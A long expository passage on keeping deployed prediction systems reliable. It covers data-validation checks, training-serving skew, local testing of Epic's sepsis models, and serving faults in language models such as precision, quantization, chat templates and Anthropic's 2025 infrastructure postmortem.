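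Suppose this time that the hospital's laboratory reports creatinine in mg/dL, as the pipeline expects, and that the schema for the laboratory's raw data requires a decimal number between 0.2 and 15. One night the laboratory switches to µmol/L, so a result of 1.0 becomes 88.4. The new results pass the type check because they are still decimal numbers, but nearly every patient's result fails the range check. Without the range check, the pipeline would convert results that need no conversion, the same fault that comparing the descriptors exposed.

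The range check works here because plausible values in the two units hardly overlap. It would miss the error if body weight switched from kilograms to pounds, since 80 kg would be recorded as 176, which is also a plausible weight in kilograms.

Limits on the share of blanks need to allow for ordinary variation. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, a study of data checks at Meta, describe a simple way to update such limits every day:

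permitted range = mean of the last seven days ± z × standard deviation of those days

Here z is the number of standard deviations that engineers will tolerate. If the share of patients without a creatinine result has averaged 15% over the past week, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, then z = 3 gives a range of 12% to 18%, and a morning when 40% of patients have no result fails the check.

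The freshness check uses timestamps rather than values. If the newest laboratory result in the 6 a.m. batch dates from the previous afternoon, the data feed has probably stalled, even if every value is valid.

### Comparing the same record twice

A batch check accepts any plausible value, including the wrong one. The remaining three steps exist to find wrong values that look right.

Over ten mornings, the hospital logs 10,000 creatinine values as the model received them and recomputes each with the training code. The two values differ in 300 cases. A faulty join in the live pipeline has swapped the results within 150 pairs of patients, so a patient with failing kidneys has a healthy patient's result and vice versa.

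The exchange only moved results between patients, so the average creatinine, the spread and the share of high values are exactly the same in both sets. Comparing averages or distributions therefore could not reveal this fault, but the paired comparison finds all 300 wrong records.

The comparison doesn't need a significance test either, because both columns describe the same patients on the same mornings, so sampling chance cannot explain a difference. The two programs should have agreed on every record, but they disagreed on 3% of them.

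To judge whether 3% matters, Almeida recommends looking at the size of the differences as well as their number, and at whether they change the predictions. The hospital can run the model on both versions of each record and count the patients who would have set off an alert under only one.

The pattern of disagreement often points to the cause. Most of the patterns below come from Almeida's guide, with examples adapted to the hospital:

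| Pattern | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Live value is always blank | Leakage in the training data | A diagnosis code that the hospital assigns after discharge |
| Live value is 0 where the training code gives a blank | Different conventions for "none" | A patient with no earlier admissions |
| Live value is usually higher | A filter that lets too much through | A count that includes cancelled medication orders |
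| Live value is usually lower | A time window that is too short | Readings since midnight instead of the last 24 hours |
| Record exists only on the live side | The model scores cases it was not meant for | A patient on dialysis |
| Values differ only in the last decimals | Rounding in different programming languages | Usually harmless |

To find records that exist in only one set, engineers have to keep unmatched records when they join the two sets. Many joins discard them by default.

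### How much skew real pipelines contain

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared a model's results on live data and research data at the University of Michigan's hospital. Their model predicts which patients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection, during their stay. They ran it on live data for nearly a year, covering 26,864 hospital stays, without showing the results to staff. They then ran it again on data for the same stays, extracted from the research database that had supplied the training data.

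| Data | AUC |
|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 |
| 2020–21, live pipeline | 0.767 |

The first two rows differ only in the year, and the last two only in the pipeline. The passage of time, which included the pandemic, slightly raised the AUC, while the live pipeline lowered it by 0.016. With only 188 infections, that drop was not statistically significant. Calibration, by contrast, worsened mainly between the two years.

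The record-by-record comparison found many differences that these averages do not show. Of the model's 8,070 features, 77% differed between the two pipelines at least once, and 20% differed in more than 1% of cases. For 46 stays, the two risk scores were more than 0.5 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. In 41 of those, the live pipeline had failed to run on many days of the stay.

To find out which differences mattered, Ötles and colleagues replaced the live features with values from the research database, one group at a time. Halfway through the study, correcting the patients' medication history raised the AUC from 0.769 to 0.787. No other group added more than 0.005. Most of the disagreements therefore did little harm, and an engineer who fixed the most frequent ones first could have spent months on features that barely affect the score.

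Some causes were ordinary faults, such as location codes that the two pipelines transformed differently. Others arose because hospital records keep changing after staff first enter them. Doctors cancel medication orders, for example, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. The team responded by using records of the medications that nurses had given, which change less afterwards than the orders do.

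These later edits complicate step four. If the hospital recomputes its features a month later from the research database, some differences will come from edits to the record rather than from the code. The hospital can tell the two apart by also saving the raw records as they stood at 6 a.m. and running the training code on those.

Sharing transformation code between training and production is a popular remedy for skew. It is worthwhile because it removes one common cause, but the features from the two pipelines still need to be compared. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends shared code and feature stores, which are central services that supply the same features for training and for use. According to the paper, these guarantee identical transformations and so remove skew by design. At Michigan, however, Ötles and colleagues applied the same preprocessing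 code in both pipelines, and the features still differed because the data had diverged before reaching that code.

Two Stanford studies provide mixed evidence on how skew affects accuracy. In *DEPLOYR*, researchers silently ran 12 models that predict abnormal laboratory results for five weeks in early 2023. All 12 had an AUC 0.01 to 0.08 lower on live data than on stored data. Skew may explain part of the drop, but so may changes over time, because the stored test data came from 2015 to 2021.

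Kim and colleagues later used the same framework for a model that predicts the results of a genetic test for blood cancers. Some features had different distributions in production despite careful mapping, but the AUC was similar on live data (0.77) and stored data (0.76). The trial was small, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.87 for the live AUC, so it could have missed a considerable drop in performance.

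### What strict checks cost

Engineers soon ignore a check that raises too many false alarms. At Meta, engineers could receive an alert whenever the share of records with a value for some feature fell by more than 30%. According to Shankar and colleagues, so many of these alerts were false alarms that engineers silenced them and eventually abandoned the method. False alarms are hard to avoid when a pipeline has many features. If it has 20,000, and the check on each one raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand, engineers get 20 false alarms a day on average.

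The replacement, called GATE, groups features that tend to change together and compares each day's summary with those of many earlier days, so a quiet Sunday is not flagged as a fault. An alert counts as correct only if a model retrained on that day's data would perform worse. On Instagram data, the share of alerts that were correct was on average 2.1 times that of the baseline method. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, only nine of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool evaluate it in live production.

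Strict checks also reject values that are new but valid, such as the renamed medications at Stanford. TensorFlow (2018), the Google project that published the company's validation software, advises developers to fix the data if the value is an error and to update the schema if it is valid. At Stanford, adding the new names to the schema would have stopped the check from rejecting them, but each new name would still have to be mapped to the old one the model had learned.

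Range checks are especially risky in medicine because the most extreme values often belong to the sickest patients. A creatinine of 16 mg/dL is outside the hospital's range, but a patient with kidney failure can have one. If the pipeline discards that record, the alert will miss a patient it was built to find. It is safer to set a limit on the number of out-of-range results in a batch. If two of 850 results are out of range, somebody should look at those patients, but 840 would suggest a problem with the data that somebody should raise with the laboratory.

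Engineers also have to decide in advance what the software should do when a check fails. Cloudflare's new software detected that the faulty file exceeded its limit of 200 features, but then it crashed. Service recovered after engineers restored an earlier version of the file, which the software could have done automatically if they had planned for it.

At Meta, the decision is whether to block a model from being retrained. Blocking too often leaves an outdated model in use, while blocking too rarely lets the model learn from faulty data. The usual test of a new model may not reveal this, because the test data come from the same days and contain the same fault. Shankar and colleagues give the example of an app release with broken sound. A model retrained during the fault learns from the corrupted audio features, so its predictions go wrong again when engineers repair the sound.

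## Testing the model on local data before relying on it

A model can receive the inputs its makers intended and still work badly at a particular hospital. The patients may be sicker than those in the training data, the hospital may define the illness differently, or the nurses may have no time to respond to the alerts. To find out whether the model works there, the hospital has to test it on its own patients, which researchers call local validation. The best evidence on what such tests reveal comes from models that warn of sepsis, because hundreds of American hospitals adopted one such model before independent researchers had properly evaluated it.

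### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Epic Systems makes the patient-record software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Wong, Ötles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. The AUC was only 0.63. With an alert at scores of 6 or more, the results were:

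| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alert went off in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Its positive predictive value was 12%. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Doctors were already treating most of the 843 sepsis patients the alert identified. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

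Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on it. Epic also made the fair point that doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients, but a study of past records can't show whether an alert would have led to earlier treatment.

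### A dispute over when sepsis begins

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but was not wrong. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In Singh's view, the model had therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

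Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only which of the model's predictions they counted:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
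| Also before staff first ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranked patients no better than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. Since antibiotics were among the model's inputs, a high score could simply reflect a doctor's suspicion. A hospital won't notice this form of leakage if it evaluates the model on complete records.

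Leakage does not explain the whole drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Less information is available early in a stay, but the Epic model's AUC fell by more than the simple model's.

### Results at other hospitals

The Michigan hospital could have been unusual. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared the model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom). This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from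 other problems in very sick people.

The individual results appear in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, by Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) of Northwell Health, a New York hospital group. The AUC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two with the lowest sepsis rates, under 5%.

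Patel and colleagues combined 22 studies of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. For the five models with more than one study, they compared the pooled AUC with Epic's own figures:

| Model predicts | Studies | Epic's AUC | Pooled AUC | Range across sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 7 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 3 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
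| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death (end-of-life care index) | 3 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Epic's figure for the deterioration model was right on average, but a hospital that relied on it could have had an AUC anywhere from 0.63 to 0.85, although the lowest value comes from a study of only 500 COVID-19 patients. For every model, Patel and colleagues attribute at least 93% of the variation between sites to real differences rather than chance.

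The pooled sepsis figure is less reliable than a reader might expect from the number of patients, because two of the three studies come from the same Michigan hospital in overlapping periods and probably include some of the same patients. Even without that overlap, the range across sites would be more useful to a hospital than the average.

### Local retraining and a second version

In a response to the meta-analysis quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. Version 2 of the sepsis model, released in 2022, has a different design, and a hospital can retrain it on data from its own past patients.

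Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. To make the systems comparable, they set the threshold at each so that the alert found 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
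| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. It also kept an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis, the test that version 1 failed. Epic's reply is therefore largely justified for hospitals that have switched and retrained. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

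Copying another hospital's alert threshold is risky. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, its alert would have found fewer than 60% of cases. Version 2 gives no reliable score during the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of the sepsis patients met the sepsis criteria before a reliable score was available, so the analysis excluded them. Because the alerts were live, they may have prompted some of the orders that the study used to identify sepsis, which would make the model appear more accurate.

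*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), tests version 2, without retraining, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUC was 0.86 when they evaluated the model once per stay, a common method. This method uses the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and from the whole stay for everyone else.

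A nurse who sees an alert doesn't know which group the patient belongs to. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also took the highest score from the previous two hours at each hour of a stay and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study also found lower AUCs when it evaluated each prediction separately, but they were still between 0.75 and 0.85 with a 12-hour window. Retraining and differences in how the teams did the calculation may each explain part of the gap.

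### A model that moved well

Accuracy does not always fall when a model is used at a new site. Duke University developed its sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, for its own hospital in North Carolina. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on 205,005 past encounters from four emergency departments in Ohio and found AUCs between 0.906 and 0.960.

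These figures are not directly comparable with Epic's 0.47. Valan and colleagues, who include some of the model's developers, counted predictions until the patient met the criteria for sepsis, even if staff had already begun treatment. They also studied only patients who arrived through an emergency department, where sepsis may be easier to predict than on a ward. But the results were consistent across the four sites, which is evidence against assuming that a model from elsewhere will fail.

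Even here, a high AUC did not guarantee a useful alert. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, the study's preprint, reports that if each department sets its threshold so that 20% of alerts are correct, the largest department finds 76% of its sepsis cases, while the department with the highest AUC, 0.960, finds only 27%. Sepsis is also rarest in that department, at about 1% of encounters.

### How prevalence changes the alerts

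Prevalence, the share of patients who have or develop the condition, affects positive predictive value (PPV) directly:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If the share of patients who deteriorate in the invented hospital falls from 5% to 2%, while the model and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the alert's PPV drops from 30% to 14%, with 16 true alerts and 98 false ones. Nurses receive fewer pages, 114 instead of 135, but they answer about six false alarms for each true one, up from just over two. To restore a PPV of 30% without missing more patients, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 4%.

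The effect is strongest for rare conditions. *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (Children's Hospital Association, 2026) describes models with an AUC above 0.92. At thresholds set for high sensitivity, it took 45 to 68 evaluations to find one child who would develop sepsis.

Sensitivity and specificity often change along with prevalence. In the Boston-area data, 0.7% of patients under 34 had sepsis, compared with 7% of those over 69. PPV was higher in the younger group, at 23% against 14%, although the formula would give that group a far lower PPV if sensitivity and specificity were the same at both ages. Among patients without sepsis, the alert went off for fewer than 1% of the younger group and about 32% of the older group. A hospital can use the formula to anticipate a problem, but it has to measure its own sensitivity and specificity.

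### Running a local test

The test should include every patient the alert would have scored during a recent period, not just clear cases. Enough of them must have deteriorated to give a useful estimate of sensitivity. If 100 patients deteriorated and the true sensitivity is 80%, the measured sensitivity will usually be between 72% and 88%. The invented hospital would have 100 such patients in two days, though it should test for longer to cover weekends and busy weeks. A 20-bed ward with one deterioration a day would need more than three months to reach 100.

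The hospital then writes down what counts as deterioration, for example a transfer to intensive care or death within 24 hours of the score. It should do this before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can pick the definition that makes the model look best. Definitions that rely on doctors' orders can miss untreated patients. The one in Wong and colleagues' 2026 study requires a culture and antibiotics, so it leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated. Physicians can review a sample of charts to see how often this happens.

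For each patient, the hospital also needs to know when staff first acted on a suspicion, and it should exclude all scores after that time. If the model updates its scores during the day, the hospital should calculate results per prediction as well as per patient.

Overall figures can hide a group for whom the alert works badly, as happened with the older patients in Boston, so the hospital should repeat the calculation and check calibration by age, sex, race and ward. If the model predicts a risk of about 10% for each of 200 patients and 40 of them deteriorate, it is underestimating their risk by half, and a doctor who reads the percentage will not be concerned enough.

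The number of alerts that staff can handle limits the choice of threshold. At the largest Ohio department, one threshold for Sepsis Watch would produce 29 alerts a day and find 84% of sepsis cases, while a higher one would produce 14 and find 55%. Suppose the nurses in the invented hospital can answer 60 pages a day, and 2% of patients deteriorate:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Missed patients |
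|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 4 |
| Higher | 60% | 96% | 12 | 39 | 8 |

Only the higher threshold is manageable. It avoids 59 false alarms a day but misses four more patients. If the hospital finds missing those patients unacceptable, it needs more nurses or a better model, because nurses who can answer 60 pages will not answer 114. The hospital could also use two thresholds. *Sepsis prediction in hospitalized children* describes a higher one that calls staff to the bedside and a lower one that only makes them aware of the risk.

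Finally, the hospital runs the model on live data without showing anyone the scores, which clinicians call silent mode and software engineers call shadow deployment. A silent run exposes faults in the data pipeline and gives a realistic count of daily alerts. It also keeps the alerts from influencing treatment, which would in turn affect the labels. Patel and colleagues consider a silent run the minimum requirement before clinical use. Valan and colleagues recommend setting the final threshold only after a silent trial in which clinicians check whether the flagged patients merit a review.

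### Alerts that come too late or reach the wrong person

A silent run can't show what people will do with an alert. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied version 1 in two Houston emergency departments, where the alert appeared only when a doctor or nurse opened the patient's chart. In half of the sepsis cases with an alert, the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. A doctor may learn nothing new from such an alert, even when it correctly identifies a patient with sepsis.

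A hospital can also calculate what share of alerts are useful to staff. On an ordinary day, 40 of the invented alert system's 135 alerts are correct. Suppose that staff are already treating 15 of those patients, and that another five deteriorate before a nurse can reach them. Then 20 of the 135 alerts are useful, or 15%, which is half the PPV. The share falls further if the nurse who receives the page can't order treatment and the doctor who can is in an operating theatre.

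Measures against alert fatigue can also create a mismatch. Many hospitals mute further alerts about a patient for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this in their 2026 study because it substantially reduced the number of alerts, though it did not make them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suspect that an early false alarm often mutes a later alert that would have mattered.

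A good workflow may partly make up for a weaker model. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two children's emergency departments where clinicians called a short team meeting about a patient after the nurse received an alert. The model was less accurate than its vendor had reported. Even so, after the launch, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner. Their time to first antibiotics fell from 112 minutes to 102, a borderline result. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6% to 4%, which could be chance. The study compared periods before and after the launch, so other changes in care may account for some of the improvement.

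## Checking that the serving software reproduces the model

A local test, such as a hospital's silent run, measures a model as one set of servers runs it. Another server with the same weights (the numbers the model learned in training) may give different answers, though people tend to assume it won't. Risk scores stay nearly the same. Two servers may compute 0.0999 and 0.1001 for the same patient, and the difference matters only if the alert threshold lies between them. Language models are much more sensitive because they write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A tiny numerical difference can therefore change one token and then everything after it.

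### How rounding changes an answer

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, the serving software picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

Computers store these scores with limited precision. The common 16-bit format bf16 keeps seven binary digits after the leading one, so between 8 and 16 it has only 128 values, 0.0625 apart. Suppose the hospital's note-drafting agent is about to describe a patient, and the exact scores are 10.01 for "stable" and 10.00 for "improving". In bf16 both become 10.00. The software breaks the tie by a fixed rule, such as choosing the token that comes first in the vocabulary, which may be "improving". Another 16-bit format, fp16, keeps ten such digits, so its values in this range are about 0.0078 apart. It stores the scores as 10.0078 and 10.00,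 so the software picks "stable". The two notes then continue from different words, and everything after that point may differ.

The order of additions also affects the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 and 0.0016 are added first, the sum rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, split long sums among many units. The order of additions depends on the type and number of chips and on how many requests they process together in a batch.

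Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a competition mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across these combinations in bf16, but did not vary in 32-bit arithmetic. The test has only 30 problems, which exaggerates the effect. The standard deviation in bf16 was about one point on a set of 500 problems.

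Averages can also hide the changes. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, gave 100 mathematics prompts to a small model in bf16 and in fp16 on the same GPU. The texts differed for 59 prompts, and in 30 of those the top two scores were exactly tied in bf16. With another small model, nine answers were correct only in bf16 and ten only in fp16, yet overall accuracy was 27% in bf16 and 28% in fp16. A third model, run with its proper conversation format, changed between right and wrong on only 2% of prompts, so the rate varies a lot. These differences are background noise rather than evidence that either format is faulty, and any test for real faults has to allow for them.

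### Compression, sampling and serving engines

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 saves about three quarters of the memory, but 4 bits can represent only 16 values, so weights that used to differ become equal. Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer released. According to *Kimi K2.6*, Moonshot AI's documentation for its open-weight model, the model comes with 4-bit weights, so a hosting company that serves it in 4 bits is reproducing it faithfully. If the company compresses a 16-bit model to 4 bits, however, it is serving a version the developer never tested.

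Most products draw each token at random according to its probability instead of decoding greedily. A setting called temperature determines how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Top-k sampling limits the draw to the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling limits it to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. A wrong setting causes no error message. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported for its K2 Thinking model to wrong sampling settings. The company's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model is reasoning.

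Serving engines, the programs that load the weights and generate text, have their own defaults and shortcuts. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five engines with a reference program, using the same weights, settings and hardware. In the worst case, a reasoning model solved 78.5% of school mathematics problems on the reference program and 61.9% on the Ollama engine. Most gaps were far smaller, and no engine was best throughout. The paper traced the differences to default settings, custom GPU code and the reuse of earlier computations. The same model's vulnerability to prompts designed to bypass its safety training varied by 8.9 points between engines, so safety test results from one engine do not fully apply to another.

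### The template that formats a conversation

A language model receives a single stream of tokens, so a chat template turns the separate messages of a conversation into that stream and adds markers showing who is speaking. The model learned one exact format in training. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which documents two language models, warns that even a missing newline or an extra space can make a model significantly worse.

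vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used serving engine. The test should have produced more than 1,200 tool calls, which are structured requests to run a program such as a search. Only 218 were valid, for three reasons:

- The template needed a setting that adds a marker to open the assistant's turn. For security, vLLM passes on only the settings that a template function declares by name, and this function accepted the setting without declaring it. The prompt therefore stopped after the user's message, and the model often carried on in plain text.
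- vLLM converted empty messages into a list containing an empty text. The template expected plain text and pasted the programming notation for the list into the prompt.
- vLLM's parser accepted only one format for the labels of tool calls. When earlier messages used another format, the model imitated it, and the parser discarded the call.

vLLM's security rule was deliberate, and the same model worked on Moonshot's own service, which rewrites the labels before the model sees them. The engineer found the main fault by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending it as finished text, which made most of the failures disappear. After the repairs, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Another 318 still failed validation, some because the model called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can produce.

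A formatting fault can also persist within a conversation. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) explains that many servers rebuild the whole prompt from structured text at every turn. If the model misplaces one marker, the server may read it as part of a tool's name, and the corrupted turn stays in the conversation. To guard against differences between training and production, the developers of Laguna format the conversation with the production template after every step in training and check that the result matches the text the model saw, character for character.

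### Three faults in Claude in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problems entirely to infrastructure faults. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all three.

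The earliest fault was in routing. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could handle a million tokens of input. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced load among servers sent many more ordinary requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Routing was "sticky", meaning that a user's later requests tended to go to the same server, so some people received repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

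On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. A change meant to speed up the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some answers to English questions, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

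The remaining fault dated back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely token at a temperature of zero and added a workaround. Claude computed token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the TPU, converted some operations to 32 bits because the chip handles those faster. Operations that should have identified the same token as most likely then sometimes identified different ones, and the most likely token dropped out of consideration.

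In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), engineers released new sampling code that dealt with the difference in precision. They removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in the compiled code. To save time, the serving software used an approximate method to find the top-k tokens, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and found user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. Engineers could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as well.

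Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and gave new versions to a small group of users first. These checks missed the faults partly because the evaluations were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can succeed despite a bad token. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms differed between platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change made that day.

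Anthropic corrected the routing, switched to an exact top-k method and moved some operations to 32 bits, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also committed to running quality evaluations continuously on the production servers and building better tools for investigating users' reports. These measures concern the servers and would not necessarily catch faults in a product's prompts or settings. The next section discusses such faults in the Claude Code incident of 2026.

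### Why averages hide a local fault

Suppose a share s of requests goes to the wrong servers, where the success rate is q instead of the usual p. The overall rate is then:

overall success = (1 − s) × p + s × q

It has fallen by s × (p − q). Even if every misrouted request fails and every other one succeeds, the fall cannot exceed s. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average can drop by at most 0.8 percentage points. With more realistic, invented success rates, it drops by much less:

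| Server pool | Share of requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99.2% | 90% |
| Wrong | 0.8% | 60% |
| All | 100% | 89.76% |

Engineers would need about 250,000 test questions in each week to have an 80% chance of detecting this fall of 0.24 points between two weeks, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. They would need only about 30 questions for each pool to detect the 30-point gap between the pools. It therefore takes far fewer questions to test every pool separately, or to record which pool, chip type and software version handled each request and split the results by those categories.

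Test questions also have to reach the faulty servers. Of 1,000 questions sent through the normal routing, about eight would arrive at the wrong pool, but none would if engineers sent them straight to a server they knew to be correct. Splitting the results by pool also reveals only faults that differ between pools. The top-k fault depended on batch size, so a pool that handled batches of many sizes could still have had an acceptable average.

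### Comparing token probabilities with a reference

Someone who has the weights and controls the servers can look below the level of right and wrong answers:

1. Let a trusted reference implementation answer a fixed set of prompts.
2. Give each server the same prompts and answers, and record the probability it assigns to each token.
3. Compare the logarithms of these probabilities with the reference, position by position.
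4. Set the tolerance from the differences among servers known to be correct, and repeat the test on every pool after each change.

Because both implementations score the same text, an early difference cannot spread. Pape and colleagues measured the typical gap in log probability over the text where an engine still agreed with the reference, and for most engines it was below 0.01. A gap of 0.1 would mean that a token's probability was off by about 10%.

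This comparison can't reveal a fault in sampling, since the server never has to choose a token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) solves this with a shared random seed. Common sampling software adds random noise, determined by the seed, to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same seed can work out which token the server should have chosen. On correct servers, more than 98% of tokens match. Where they differ, the method measures how much higher the total was for the verifier's token than for the server's.

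Karvonen and colleagues' method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's intermediate results in 8 bits, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They also simulated a sampling fault in which, for 1% of tokens, the software ignored the model's scores and chose at random among the top few candidates. They detected this fault reliably in one model. In another, they missed the mildest version when they accepted several GPU types as correct, because harmless differences between the GPUs hid it. It became detectable when they used the same hardware for serving and checking, or gave more weight to rare large differences.

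A second version of the method compares compressed records of the model's internal activity. It needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization, but like the comparison of probabilities, it can't check the sampling. If the verifier starts from the same badly formatted prompt as the server, their results will match on every token and the template fault will go unnoticed.

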